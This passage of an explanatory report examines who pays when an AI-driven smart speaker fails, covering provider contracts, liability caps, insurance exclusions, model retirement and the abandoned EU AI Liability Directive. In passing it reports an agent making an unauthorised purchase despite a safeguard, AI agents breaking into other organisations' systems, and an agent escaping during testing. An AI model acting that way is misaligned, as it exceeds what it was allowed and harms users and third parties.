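None of these indemnities covers fire damage to a kitchen, but the one that customers give OpenAI might. Customers must cover claims "related to" their applications, and the cap on liability doesn't apply to indemnities. If the household sued OpenAI instead of the speaker's maker and won €40,000, OpenAI could claim the money from the maker, even if OpenAI's own safety filter had caused the fire. EU law prevents a contract from reducing the victim's rights, but this clause only moves the cost after the victim has been paid. Courts in several countries read such clauses narrowly when a company wants compensation for its own carelessness, so the maker would have a reasonable defence.

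Anthropic's customers have to cover claims related to their inputs. The clause seems aimed at customers who submit other people's data, but a spoken command to an oven is also an input, so a determined lawyer could try to apply the clause to claims arising from it.

### What has changed since 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five offered their services "as is", disclaimed warranties and excluded most kinds of damages. Four limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price the customer had paid. Anthropic's indemnity was the widest. It required businesses that used its API to cover essentially any claim related to that use, even if they had followed the rules.

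By the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others in offering customers copyright protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic has since narrowed the indemnity it demands, and OpenAI's business customers have the documentation warranty. Part of the difference from the 2023 study arises because it used OpenAI's general terms of use, not its business terms. These providers still don't guarantee accurate answers or accept liability for lost profits, and liability caps still depend on fees.

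A large buyer can get better terms. On 30 April 2026 the US government approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies. It gives them a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service, removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, and lifts the liability cap for injury or death caused by negligence. The cap still applies to property damage caused by negligence, such as damage from a fire in an agency's kitchen.

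### What the speaker's maker could recover

Suppose the maker has 50,000 speakers in use and pays the provider €2 a year for each. The fees total €100,000 a year, which is also the cap. The other sums in the table are invented too.

| Event | Cost to the maker | Most it could recover from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retires a snapshot, and the maker tests and installs another | €80,000 | Nothing |
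| No successor is safe with ovens, and 5,000 households get €50 back | €250,000 | Nothing |
| The provider withdraws the model for 18 days, and the maker loses sales | €300,000 | Nothing |
| The provider's new filter causes 30 kitchen fires at €40,000 each | €1,200,000 | €100,000 |

Retiring a model with the promised notice isn't a breach, so the first two losses stay with the maker. Anthropic's terms also exclude lost revenue and the cost of buying a substitute service, which are the main losses when a model disappears. If a court held the provider responsible for three quarters of the fire damage, the provider's share would be €900,000. The cap covers negligence and strict product liability claims as well as contract claims, so it would probably reduce that share to €100,000.

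The cap is based only on fees already paid, so it depends on how much the speaker uses the model, not on how much damage the speaker can do. A maker whose device sends few requests gets very little protection, even if each request can light an oven. If the provider halves its prices, the cap also halves. The cap is lowest in the first few weeks after launch, when a fault in the oven commands is most likely to come to light. After six weeks of sales, the maker might have paid only €2,000.

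Seven model replacements at €80,000 each would cost €560,000, or €11.20 per speaker. The maker can include that in the price, but it can't sensibly add another €22 per speaker for fires that will probably never happen, so it needs better contract terms, insurance or a safer design.

### Clauses that would narrow the gap

| Clause | What the maker gains | Chance for a small buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | The model stays the same until it retires | Good; often the maker only has to ask for a dated version |
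| Longer notice | More time to test and to roll back | Fair, by choosing a host with longer notice or paying for extended access |
| Notice of changes to filters and routing | A warning before behaviour changes | Poor |
| Notice of safety incidents | A warning when the model fails in someone else's product | Poor, though a provider may offer an email list |
| Deposit of the weights | A copy to run if the supplier fails | Almost none with a leading provider |
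| Help with leaving | Continued service and data during a move | Fair in the EU |
| Shared recall costs | Part of the bill when the model is at fault | Almost none with a leading provider |

The table reflects bargaining power more than legal difficulty. A bank can tell its supplier that the law requires the bank to have an exit clause, but a speaker company has no such argument. None of these clauses is hard to write. An incident clause, for example, could require the provider to email a named address within 72 hours of confirming that a model ignores or reverses simple instructions. That address should be a shared mailbox, so that notices still reach the maker after an engineer leaves.

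Published model clauses offer limited help. In March 2025 an EU community of public buyers updated its model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for others. They cover documentation, transparency and human oversight, but leave liability and payment to the rest of the contract. In April an expert group set up by the European Commission published voluntary standard clauses for cloud contracts, including clauses on switching, business continuity, liability and changes to the terms. A small maker could still email the relevant clauses to its provider, which costs less than hiring a lawyer to draft terms the provider is likely to refuse.

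The EU's Data Act gives customers some legal help with leaving a supplier. Since September 2025 it has let customers of cloud services switch on no more than two months' notice, and the old supplier must normally complete the move within 30 days after that. The Act clearly covers a host such as Google Cloud, but its definition fits a bare model API less well. It helps customers move their data elsewhere, but the speaker's maker mostly needs more time with the old model.

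Software buyers sometimes have a neutral agent hold a copy of the source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support. A product maker could ask for the same arrangement for a model's weights. The agent would also need the software that runs the model, and the maker would need a licence to use both, suitable servers and an occasional test that the package works. A leading provider has good reason to refuse, because the weights are its most valuable asset and each extra copy could be stolen. A small company that sells only speech recognition might agree, and it is more likely to go bankrupt. For the main model, keeping an open-weight model as a backup would achieve much the same thing without the provider's consent.

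Deposited weights would not help if the provider withdrew the model as unsafe, since the maker would hold a copy of the same unsafe model.

A supplier will realistically agree to share recall costs only if it needs the customer. If a start-up supplies a speech filter and the speaker company is its largest buyer, the two might agree that the start-up pays half of any recall its filter causes, up to €250,000. The start-up can keep that promise only if it has enough cash or insurance, so the contract should require proof of insurance every year.

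### When a court may set a term aside

The EU's general directive on unfair contract terms protects only consumers, but some countries, including Germany, also protect businesses. German courts review standard terms between businesses and generally refuse to let a company exclude liability for gross negligence, or limit its liability so much that the company's main obligation means little. A German court could strike down a cap of one year's fees. However, Anthropic and OpenAI choose Irish law for their EU customers, and a German product maker that buys from their Irish companies is usually bound by that choice. Irish law lets a supplier exclude the usual promise of skill and care when its customer is a business. Under Anthropic's terms, an arbitrator in Dublin would decide the dispute in private, so a successful challenge might not help other customers.

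The Data Act's test for unfair terms between businesses covers only terms about data. If a provider lost the speaker's voice recordings through gross negligence, a clause excluding its liability would probably not bind the maker. The test would not affect the cap on liability for a kitchen fire.

California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe. In April 2025, in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw, the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though companies may still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach. A provider that hid a known fault from a product's maker might therefore lose its cap on damages, while one that overlooked the fault would keep it. OpenAI's contract also lifts the cap for gross negligence, while Anthropic's has no such exception beyond whatever the law imposes.

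Legislation changes standard terms more reliably than lawsuits do. In November 2023, when Australia strengthened its protection of small businesses against unfair standard terms, Google Cloud edited five clauses and added a section for Australian customers. Google Cloud also added terms for the EU Data Act in September 2025, three days before the Act began to apply.

### Which policies still cover AI

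A manufacturer normally buys product liability insurance, which pays when its product injures people or damages their property. The speaker's maker would claim on that policy after a fire, but some insurers have started to exclude AI from this coverage.

Many American business policies use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company. Since January 2026, Verisk has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes coverage for injury and property damage from general liability policies, and another removes it from policies that cover only products and completed work. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. The speaker's model fits this definition even when its only output is a command to an oven.

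The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies that cover directors and professional errors. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. The requests don't show how many policies have changed, but product policies usually run for a year. If a maker supports its speaker for seven years, its insurer can add an exclusion at any of six renewals, and the maker remains liable to the household whether or not the insurer does.

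Other insurers sell cover for the risk their competitors are dropping. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and pays when a model performs below an agreed level. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays damages and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could qualify. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

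All this cover depends on a measurement of how well the product worked at the start. The maker could offer its household test set, on which the old model got 970 of 1,000 commands right. An insurer would probably want the test repeated whenever the model changes, and might refuse to pay if the provider had switched to an untested model. Repeated testing could therefore add to the cost of each of the seven replacements, even if the policy itself is cheap.

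### Whether insurance pays when a model disappears

No ordinary policy pays for a planned retirement. Insurance covers accidents, and a shutdown that the provider announced 60 days earlier isn't one.

A sudden withdrawal is closer to an insurable event. Many cyber policies cover income a company loses when a supplier's computers fail, usually after a waiting period of some hours. The failure typically has to result from a cyberattack or an unplanned system fault. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its computers were working and it was complying with a government order, a cause that such policies often exclude. A provider that withdraws a model because it has found a flaw is also acting deliberately. The product's maker would need a policy that names the "withdrawal of a third-party AI model" as a trigger. Insurers may not offer this, and would probably charge extra if they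 did.

Recall insurance, which is bought separately, pays to warn customers and to repair or replace products, normally when using them could injure someone. It should cover a speaker that turns on ovens by mistake but would not cover one that has only stopped responding.

### One flaw in many homes

Insurers can price fire coverage because house fires mostly happen independently. A flaw in a popular AI model, however, can affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

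A comparable event happened in ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and thought insurance would cover 10% to 20% of that. CrowdStrike released a fix within hours, but a flawed model might stay in use for months before anyone noticed that the fires it caused were connected.

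Insurers limit this risk partly through the way they count claims. Suppose the maker's policy pays up to €1 million for any one cause and €2 million a year, and the maker bears the first €10,000 of each claim. If the 30 fires count as one claim because they share a cause, the insurer pays €1 million and the maker bears €200,000. If they count as 30 claims, the insurer pays €30,000 on each, or €900,000 in total, and the maker bears €300,000. A single claim is better for the maker here, but with 60 fires the maker would bear €1.4 million under a single claim and €600,000 under separate claims.

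An insurer that pays for the fires takes over the maker's claim against the provider, which is still capped at €100,000. Since the insurer can't pass much of the loss up the supply chain either, it may well ask for a button on the oven before it agrees to insure the speaker.

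## Arguments over who should bear the cost

Under current law and standard contracts, the speaker's maker usually pays for failures, including some that the provider could have prevented more easily. The argument over whether that is fair is a new version of an old one about ordinary software.

### The older fight over software liability

American software companies have seldom had to pay for the damage their mistakes cause. Their licences disclaim most liability, and customers who lose only money generally can't sue in tort. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) adds that US courts have typically treated standalone code as a service, and that claimants struggle to show that software directly caused a harm in the physical world. Companies can also blame the criminals who exploit their bugs.

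The Biden administration proposed to change this in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It wanted Congress to make software companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, and to stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. It argued that responsibility belongs with whoever is most able to prevent harm, which would usually not be the end user or a volunteer whose open-source code ends up in somebody else's product.

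Excusing volunteers from liability doesn't remove the flaws in their code, though, so a company that sells a product containing that code would be liable for mistakes it didn't make. Liability might also drive out small companies, which can't spread the cost of audits and insurance over millions of customers. Setting a standard of care is harder still, because all software has bugs and a court would need to know which ones a careful company would have caught. Security practice also changes too quickly for a fixed checklist.

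As a compromise, the administration suggested a safe harbour to protect companies that followed recognised secure development practices. Companies would know in advance what they had to do, although a company could do all of it and still sell a dangerous product. Congress never passed such a law. In January 2026 the Trump administration dropped a rule requiring federal agencies to collect signed statements from software suppliers about their security practices, and let each agency decide what to ask for. By contrast, the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which allows fines for makers of insecure products.

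Safe harbours have returned in proposals for AI. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that private bodies certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Haykel points out that these bodies would need developers as paying clients and might compete by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. Haykel suggests considering narrower protection, such as a defence only against claims by the companies and users who chose the product. If a smart speaker built on a provider's model caused an oven fire, a neighbour could still sue the provider, but the speaker's maker couldn't.

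Haykel also argues that the old reasons for protecting software from liability don't apply well to AI agents, because agents act on their own. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against such purchases. A speaker that turns on an oven can cause harm just as directly.

### The cheapest way to prevent a fire

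The Biden administration's reasoning resembles an economic test that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi began developing in the 1960s. Under this test, liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to prevent it.

Suppose that 50,000 speakers would cause ten oven fires a year, each costing €40,000, if nobody took precautions. For €60,000 a year, the maker could add a confirmation step that prevents nine fires in ten. For €150,000 a year, the provider could train and test its model on household commands, which would prevent six in ten. If both acted, there would be an average of 0.4 fires a year. The table compares the results if each company does whatever is cheapest for itself. The two columns on the right are for a case in which 20 similar products, each from a different maker, use the same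 model.

| Who bears the loss | One product: who acts | Total yearly cost | Twenty products: who acts | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The households | Nobody | €400,000 | Nobody | €8,000,000 |
| The provider | Provider | €310,000 | Provider | €3,350,000 |
| The maker | Maker | €100,000 | All 20 makers | €2,000,000 |
| Provider and maker, half each | Maker | €100,000 | Provider and all 20 makers | €1,670,000 |

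With one product, the maker can prevent fires most cheaply. If it bears the loss, it spends €60,000 on the confirmation step and pays €40,000 for the remaining fire, far less than it would pay for ten fires. If the provider bears the loss, it spends €150,000 on training and still pays for four fires, while the maker has no reason to prevent fires.

With 20 products, training the model becomes worthwhile for the provider, because it still costs €150,000 but now makes all 20 products safer. After the makers add their confirmation steps, 20 fires a year remain, and the provider's half of the loss is €400,000. Training would cut the fires to eight, so the provider would pay €150,000 for training and €160,000 for fires, saving €90,000.

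The rule also works with an unequal split, as long as the provider's share is between about 31% and 58%. Below that range the provider won't pay for training, and above it the makers won't pay for the confirmation step. A contract can also undo the rule by requiring the makers to repay the provider's share. The provider then has no reason to train the model, and the total cost goes back up to €2 million.

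Companies could also agree on the cheapest precautions regardless of who is liable. A provider that had to pay for every fire could refuse to let ovens use its model unless they had a confirmation step. That would work well for a provider with 20 customers, but one with thousands could hardly check what each had built.

In practice nobody has figures this precise. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) lists factors a court could consider instead, including each company's expertise, the stage at which safety measures are most efficient, and whether a component supplier should have foreseen the use. Haykel thinks the economic test often favors holding developers liable, because they control a system's design, training data and safety protocols, while users have little expertise or control. But that mainly compares developers with users. The speaker's maker falls somewhere in the middle,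 since it can't correct the model but designed everything between the model and the oven.

### Provider or product maker

The main argument for making the provider pay is that only the provider can inspect and correct the model. Test results suggest that providers have considerable control over how their models behave. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites a child-safety benchmark on which scores for emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Hilbert concludes that such failures are commercial choices. That goes a little far, since a developer may also not know how to fix a fault, but a 90-point gap is hard to explain if all the developers tried equally hard.

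The provider can reply that it doesn't know what its customers build. If it had to pay for every fire in an oven connected to its model, it might raise prices for all its customers, including those whose products can't start fires, such as recipe apps. Or it might forbid customers to connect its model to appliances, as Google Cloud's ban on high-risk activities may already do.

The product maker chose to let a language model operate an oven and earns money from doing so. It knows the dangers of an oven, and a confirmation step is cheap to add. But the maker is often a small company that can't see inside the model, and if it goes bankrupt, the household may get no compensation. In the example with 20 products, putting the whole loss on the makers leaves the provider with no reason to spend €150,000 on training that would prevent €480,000 of fire damage.

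Williams and colleagues consider a similar choice for regulators. They ask whether those who modify a foundation model should have legal duties of their own, in addition to the original developer's. Regulators could require them to test the modified model for dangerous abilities and report incidents. But there are a great many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and one set of rules is unlikely to suit them all. Regulators could instead require the original developer to limit what others can change, but the developer might then become too restrictive, and regulators might have no way to intervene if its limits failed. Or they could rely on tort law and voluntary guidance, which may be too weak.

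Under one proposal, governments would start with the original developer. They would issue guidance for both original developers and downstream companies, and any rules for original developers would cover the risks from later modifications. Downstream companies would have targeted duties only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

This argument is persuasive for the dangers it addresses, such as help with biological weapons, because one badly modified model could do enormous harm and the original developer has the most resources to prevent it. It is less persuasive for smart speakers. A small company may be unable to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons, but it can add a confirmation step. The analysis also leaves out companies that use a model without modifying it, which is roughly what the speaker's maker does.

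### Sharing the loss

Hilbert would divide liability according to the decisions each party made. The developer chooses a model's objective and training, the product's maker chooses where to use it, the user gives it instructions, and somebody has to watch for harm afterwards. Hilbert compares a model to a die with a huge number of sides. The developer sets the odds of each roll, so it can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the model is unpredictable. Where nobody can separate the contributions, each company would be liable for the whole loss.

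A court would still have to decide how large each share is. Hilbert suggests borrowing from the US law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which a polluter that claims to owe only part of the bill has to prove it. For the oven fire, the provider would have to prove that it caused only a quarter of the damage. That seems fair, because the provider has the records.

Mozilla (2025) published a report by the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila that also favours sharing the cost. Companies along the supply chain would be liable if a claimant could show they were at fault, and the law would make fault easier to prove and evidence easier to get. Courts and regulators would apply stricter rules in some cases. Basing liability on fault rewards careful companies, but the household might have to investigate several of them.

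Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, would avoid that problem by making a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system. The injured person would know whom to sue and wouldn't need to prove carelessness. The companies would then have to settle between themselves who bears the cost. If the speaker's maker were the operator and its contract with the provider capped the provider's liability, the maker would bear most of it.

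The injured person may also have to bear a share. Suppose an American household left a plastic chopping board in the oven, and a jury in a negligence case finds the household 10% at fault for a fire that caused $40,000 in damage. In most states the household would get $36,000. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia it would get nothing, because any fault bars the claim. If the jury put the household's fault at exactly 50%, ten more states would give it nothing, by Haykel's count, and 35 would give it $20,000. Haykel worries that developers will use these rules to blame users who simply trusted an agent to do what it was sold to do.

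### A common fund

A fund could pay victims without anyone proving fault. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, funded by a tax on each dose. According to Hilbert, about 60% of its awards come from settlements the government reaches without concluding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund for smart speakers could likewise pay for a burnt kitchen without anyone determining whether the model, the filter or the maker's code caused the fire.

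But a fund can make companies less careful. In the example with one product, fires cost €8 per speaker per year without the confirmation step and €0.80 with it. If every maker pays the same €4 into the fund, adding the step saves a maker nothing. Makers with safe products would also stay out of a voluntary fund, since they would be paying for their competitors' fires. Haykel adds that nobody has the data to set the right fee, and suggests starting with pilot schemes in narrow areas, such as unauthorised payments by AI agents.

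The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund avoids part of this problem by paying victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then trying to recover the money from that company. This is probably the best version of the idea for AI products, because the household would be paid quickly and a careless company would still expect a bill. The fund would cost the public most when a maker had gone bankrupt, which is also when the household would need it most.

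### How long a model should stay available

These rules all deal with harm, so they would not help a product maker whose provider retires a sound model on 60 days' notice. Neither EU nor US law sets a minimum for how long an AI model must stay available.

A minimum support period for models would be the most direct remedy. The EU already expects the maker of a smart speaker to provide security fixes for at least five years, so it could also require the model's provider to keep a snapshot running for as long as products need it. The cost depends on how many models the provider would have to run at once, which is roughly the number it releases each year times the number of years it keeps each one. A provider that releases six models a year and keeps each for 15.8 months runs about eight. If it had to keep each for seven years, it would run 42, many of them using expensive chips to serve a few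 customers.

A narrower rule would be cheaper. Every two years, Canonical picks one version of its Ubuntu operating system to receive five years of standard support. A model provider that did the same would have two or three such models running at any time. The speaker's maker could then replace its model once or twice in seven years, instead of five to seven times as it does now.

Long support also keeps weaker models in use. GPT-4o, which was the default model in FoloToy's teddy bear, scored 8% on the grooming and manipulation test, while GPT-5.2 scored 90%. If OpenAI had guaranteed seven years of support at launch, toy makers could have kept using GPT-4o until 2031. But newer models aren't always safer, and GPT-5.4 scored 77% on the same test, below GPT-5.2. Long support would also require providers to defend dozens of old models against new jailbreaks. A sensible rule would let a provider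 withdraw a model early for a documented safety reason. An outside body would have to check the reason, because otherwise providers could cite safety whenever a model stopped making money.

Longer notice would probably achieve the most for the least money. With 12 months' notice, the maker could test a new model's heating control through a whole winter while the old one was still available. The provider would have to decide on retirement earlier, so it might misjudge demand and run an unpopular model for a few extra months. Microsoft already sets a retirement date when it launches a model, so this is feasible.

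A provider could also publish a model's weights when it retires the model. Elon Musk's company xAI did something like this in August 2025, when it released the weights of Grok 2.5, an older model. The speaker's maker could then keep using the same model for as long as it was willing to pay for servers. But published weights can't be recalled, and anyone can strip out their safeguards. Publication is therefore reasonable for a small speech model but a poor choice for a model that can find security holes. Most leading providers would also resist publishing a retired model because it may reveal how its successors work.

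Standard interfaces would make it easier to switch providers. Many companies already accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, gives models a common way to connect to tools. With standard interfaces, the maker would have less code to rewrite, especially in a product like the speaker, where the model operates devices. The maker would still have to run its whole test set on the new model.

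### The directive Europe abandoned

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder law, the AI Liability Directive. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* sets out the proposal's history. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's behaviour unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission argued that effective liability would give companies an economic reason to follow safety rules.

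The proposed directive would have mattered most for losses that product liability law leaves out, such as those of a job applicant whom a program rejects because of race, or of a property company whose building burns. The household with the burnt kitchen would have gained little, because the voice assistant is probably not high-risk and the household already has an easier claim under the Product Liability Directive. The proposal did not address keeping models available.

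The European Parliament put the proposed AI Liability Directive aside until it had passed the AI Act. In September 2024 its research service recommended widening the proposal to cover general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation on software liability. That would have brought the EU close to what the Biden administration had wanted. The Commission instead announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. In May 2025 Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and the withdrawal became official that October.

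Both sides said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of national rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports the reply from Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who was steering the proposal through Parliament, that the EU already has 27 different liability laws and could combine them. Virkkunen has a point, because each country writes a directive into its own law, but dropping the directive leaves the 27 existing laws as they are. A regulation, which applies directly in every country, would answer both concerns.

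Kai Zenner, who works for the MEP Axel Voss, defended the directive on commercial grounds, saying that trust in European AI would increase demand for it (Simmons & Simmons, *AI Liability Directive*, 2025). Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to revive an updated version of the directive (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*). But on 3 December 2025 Parliament's legal affairs committee voted by a large majority against taking the Commission to court over the withdrawal. According to Bertuzzi's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (2025), centre-right opposition was decisive, and progressive members gave way to avoid harming another lawsuit.

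The dispute returned after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. On 22 October Parliament debated the global governance of AI, and the Socialists called on the Commission to bring the directive back (S&D Group, *S&Ds on AI governance*, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and asked why AI companies should be different. For damage like a burnt kitchen, they are mostly treated the same way already, because the new product liability rules count software as a product. The comparison is also less useful for deciding how much the supplier of a part should pay.

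Van Sparrentak also wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). This would change more than her other demand. The Product Liability Directive covers products that companies have put on the market, so it probably wouldn't help the victim of an agent that escaped during a test. Stanciuc also cites a Politico report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

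Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which don't apply yet. She also argued that Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. The new product liability rules haven't yet been tested in court, which is a good reason to wait, but waiting doesn't help people whose losses those rules exclude. Benifei objected that relying on the AI Act isn't enough because its fines can punish a company without compensating the victims (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

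The centre-right is also divided. In the same debate, Voss proposed an international inspection system for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, with liability requirements and mandatory testing before release.

Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance" among national governments in the Council and had not expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Any new proposal would need those governments' approval and would probably stall again unless they have changed their minds.
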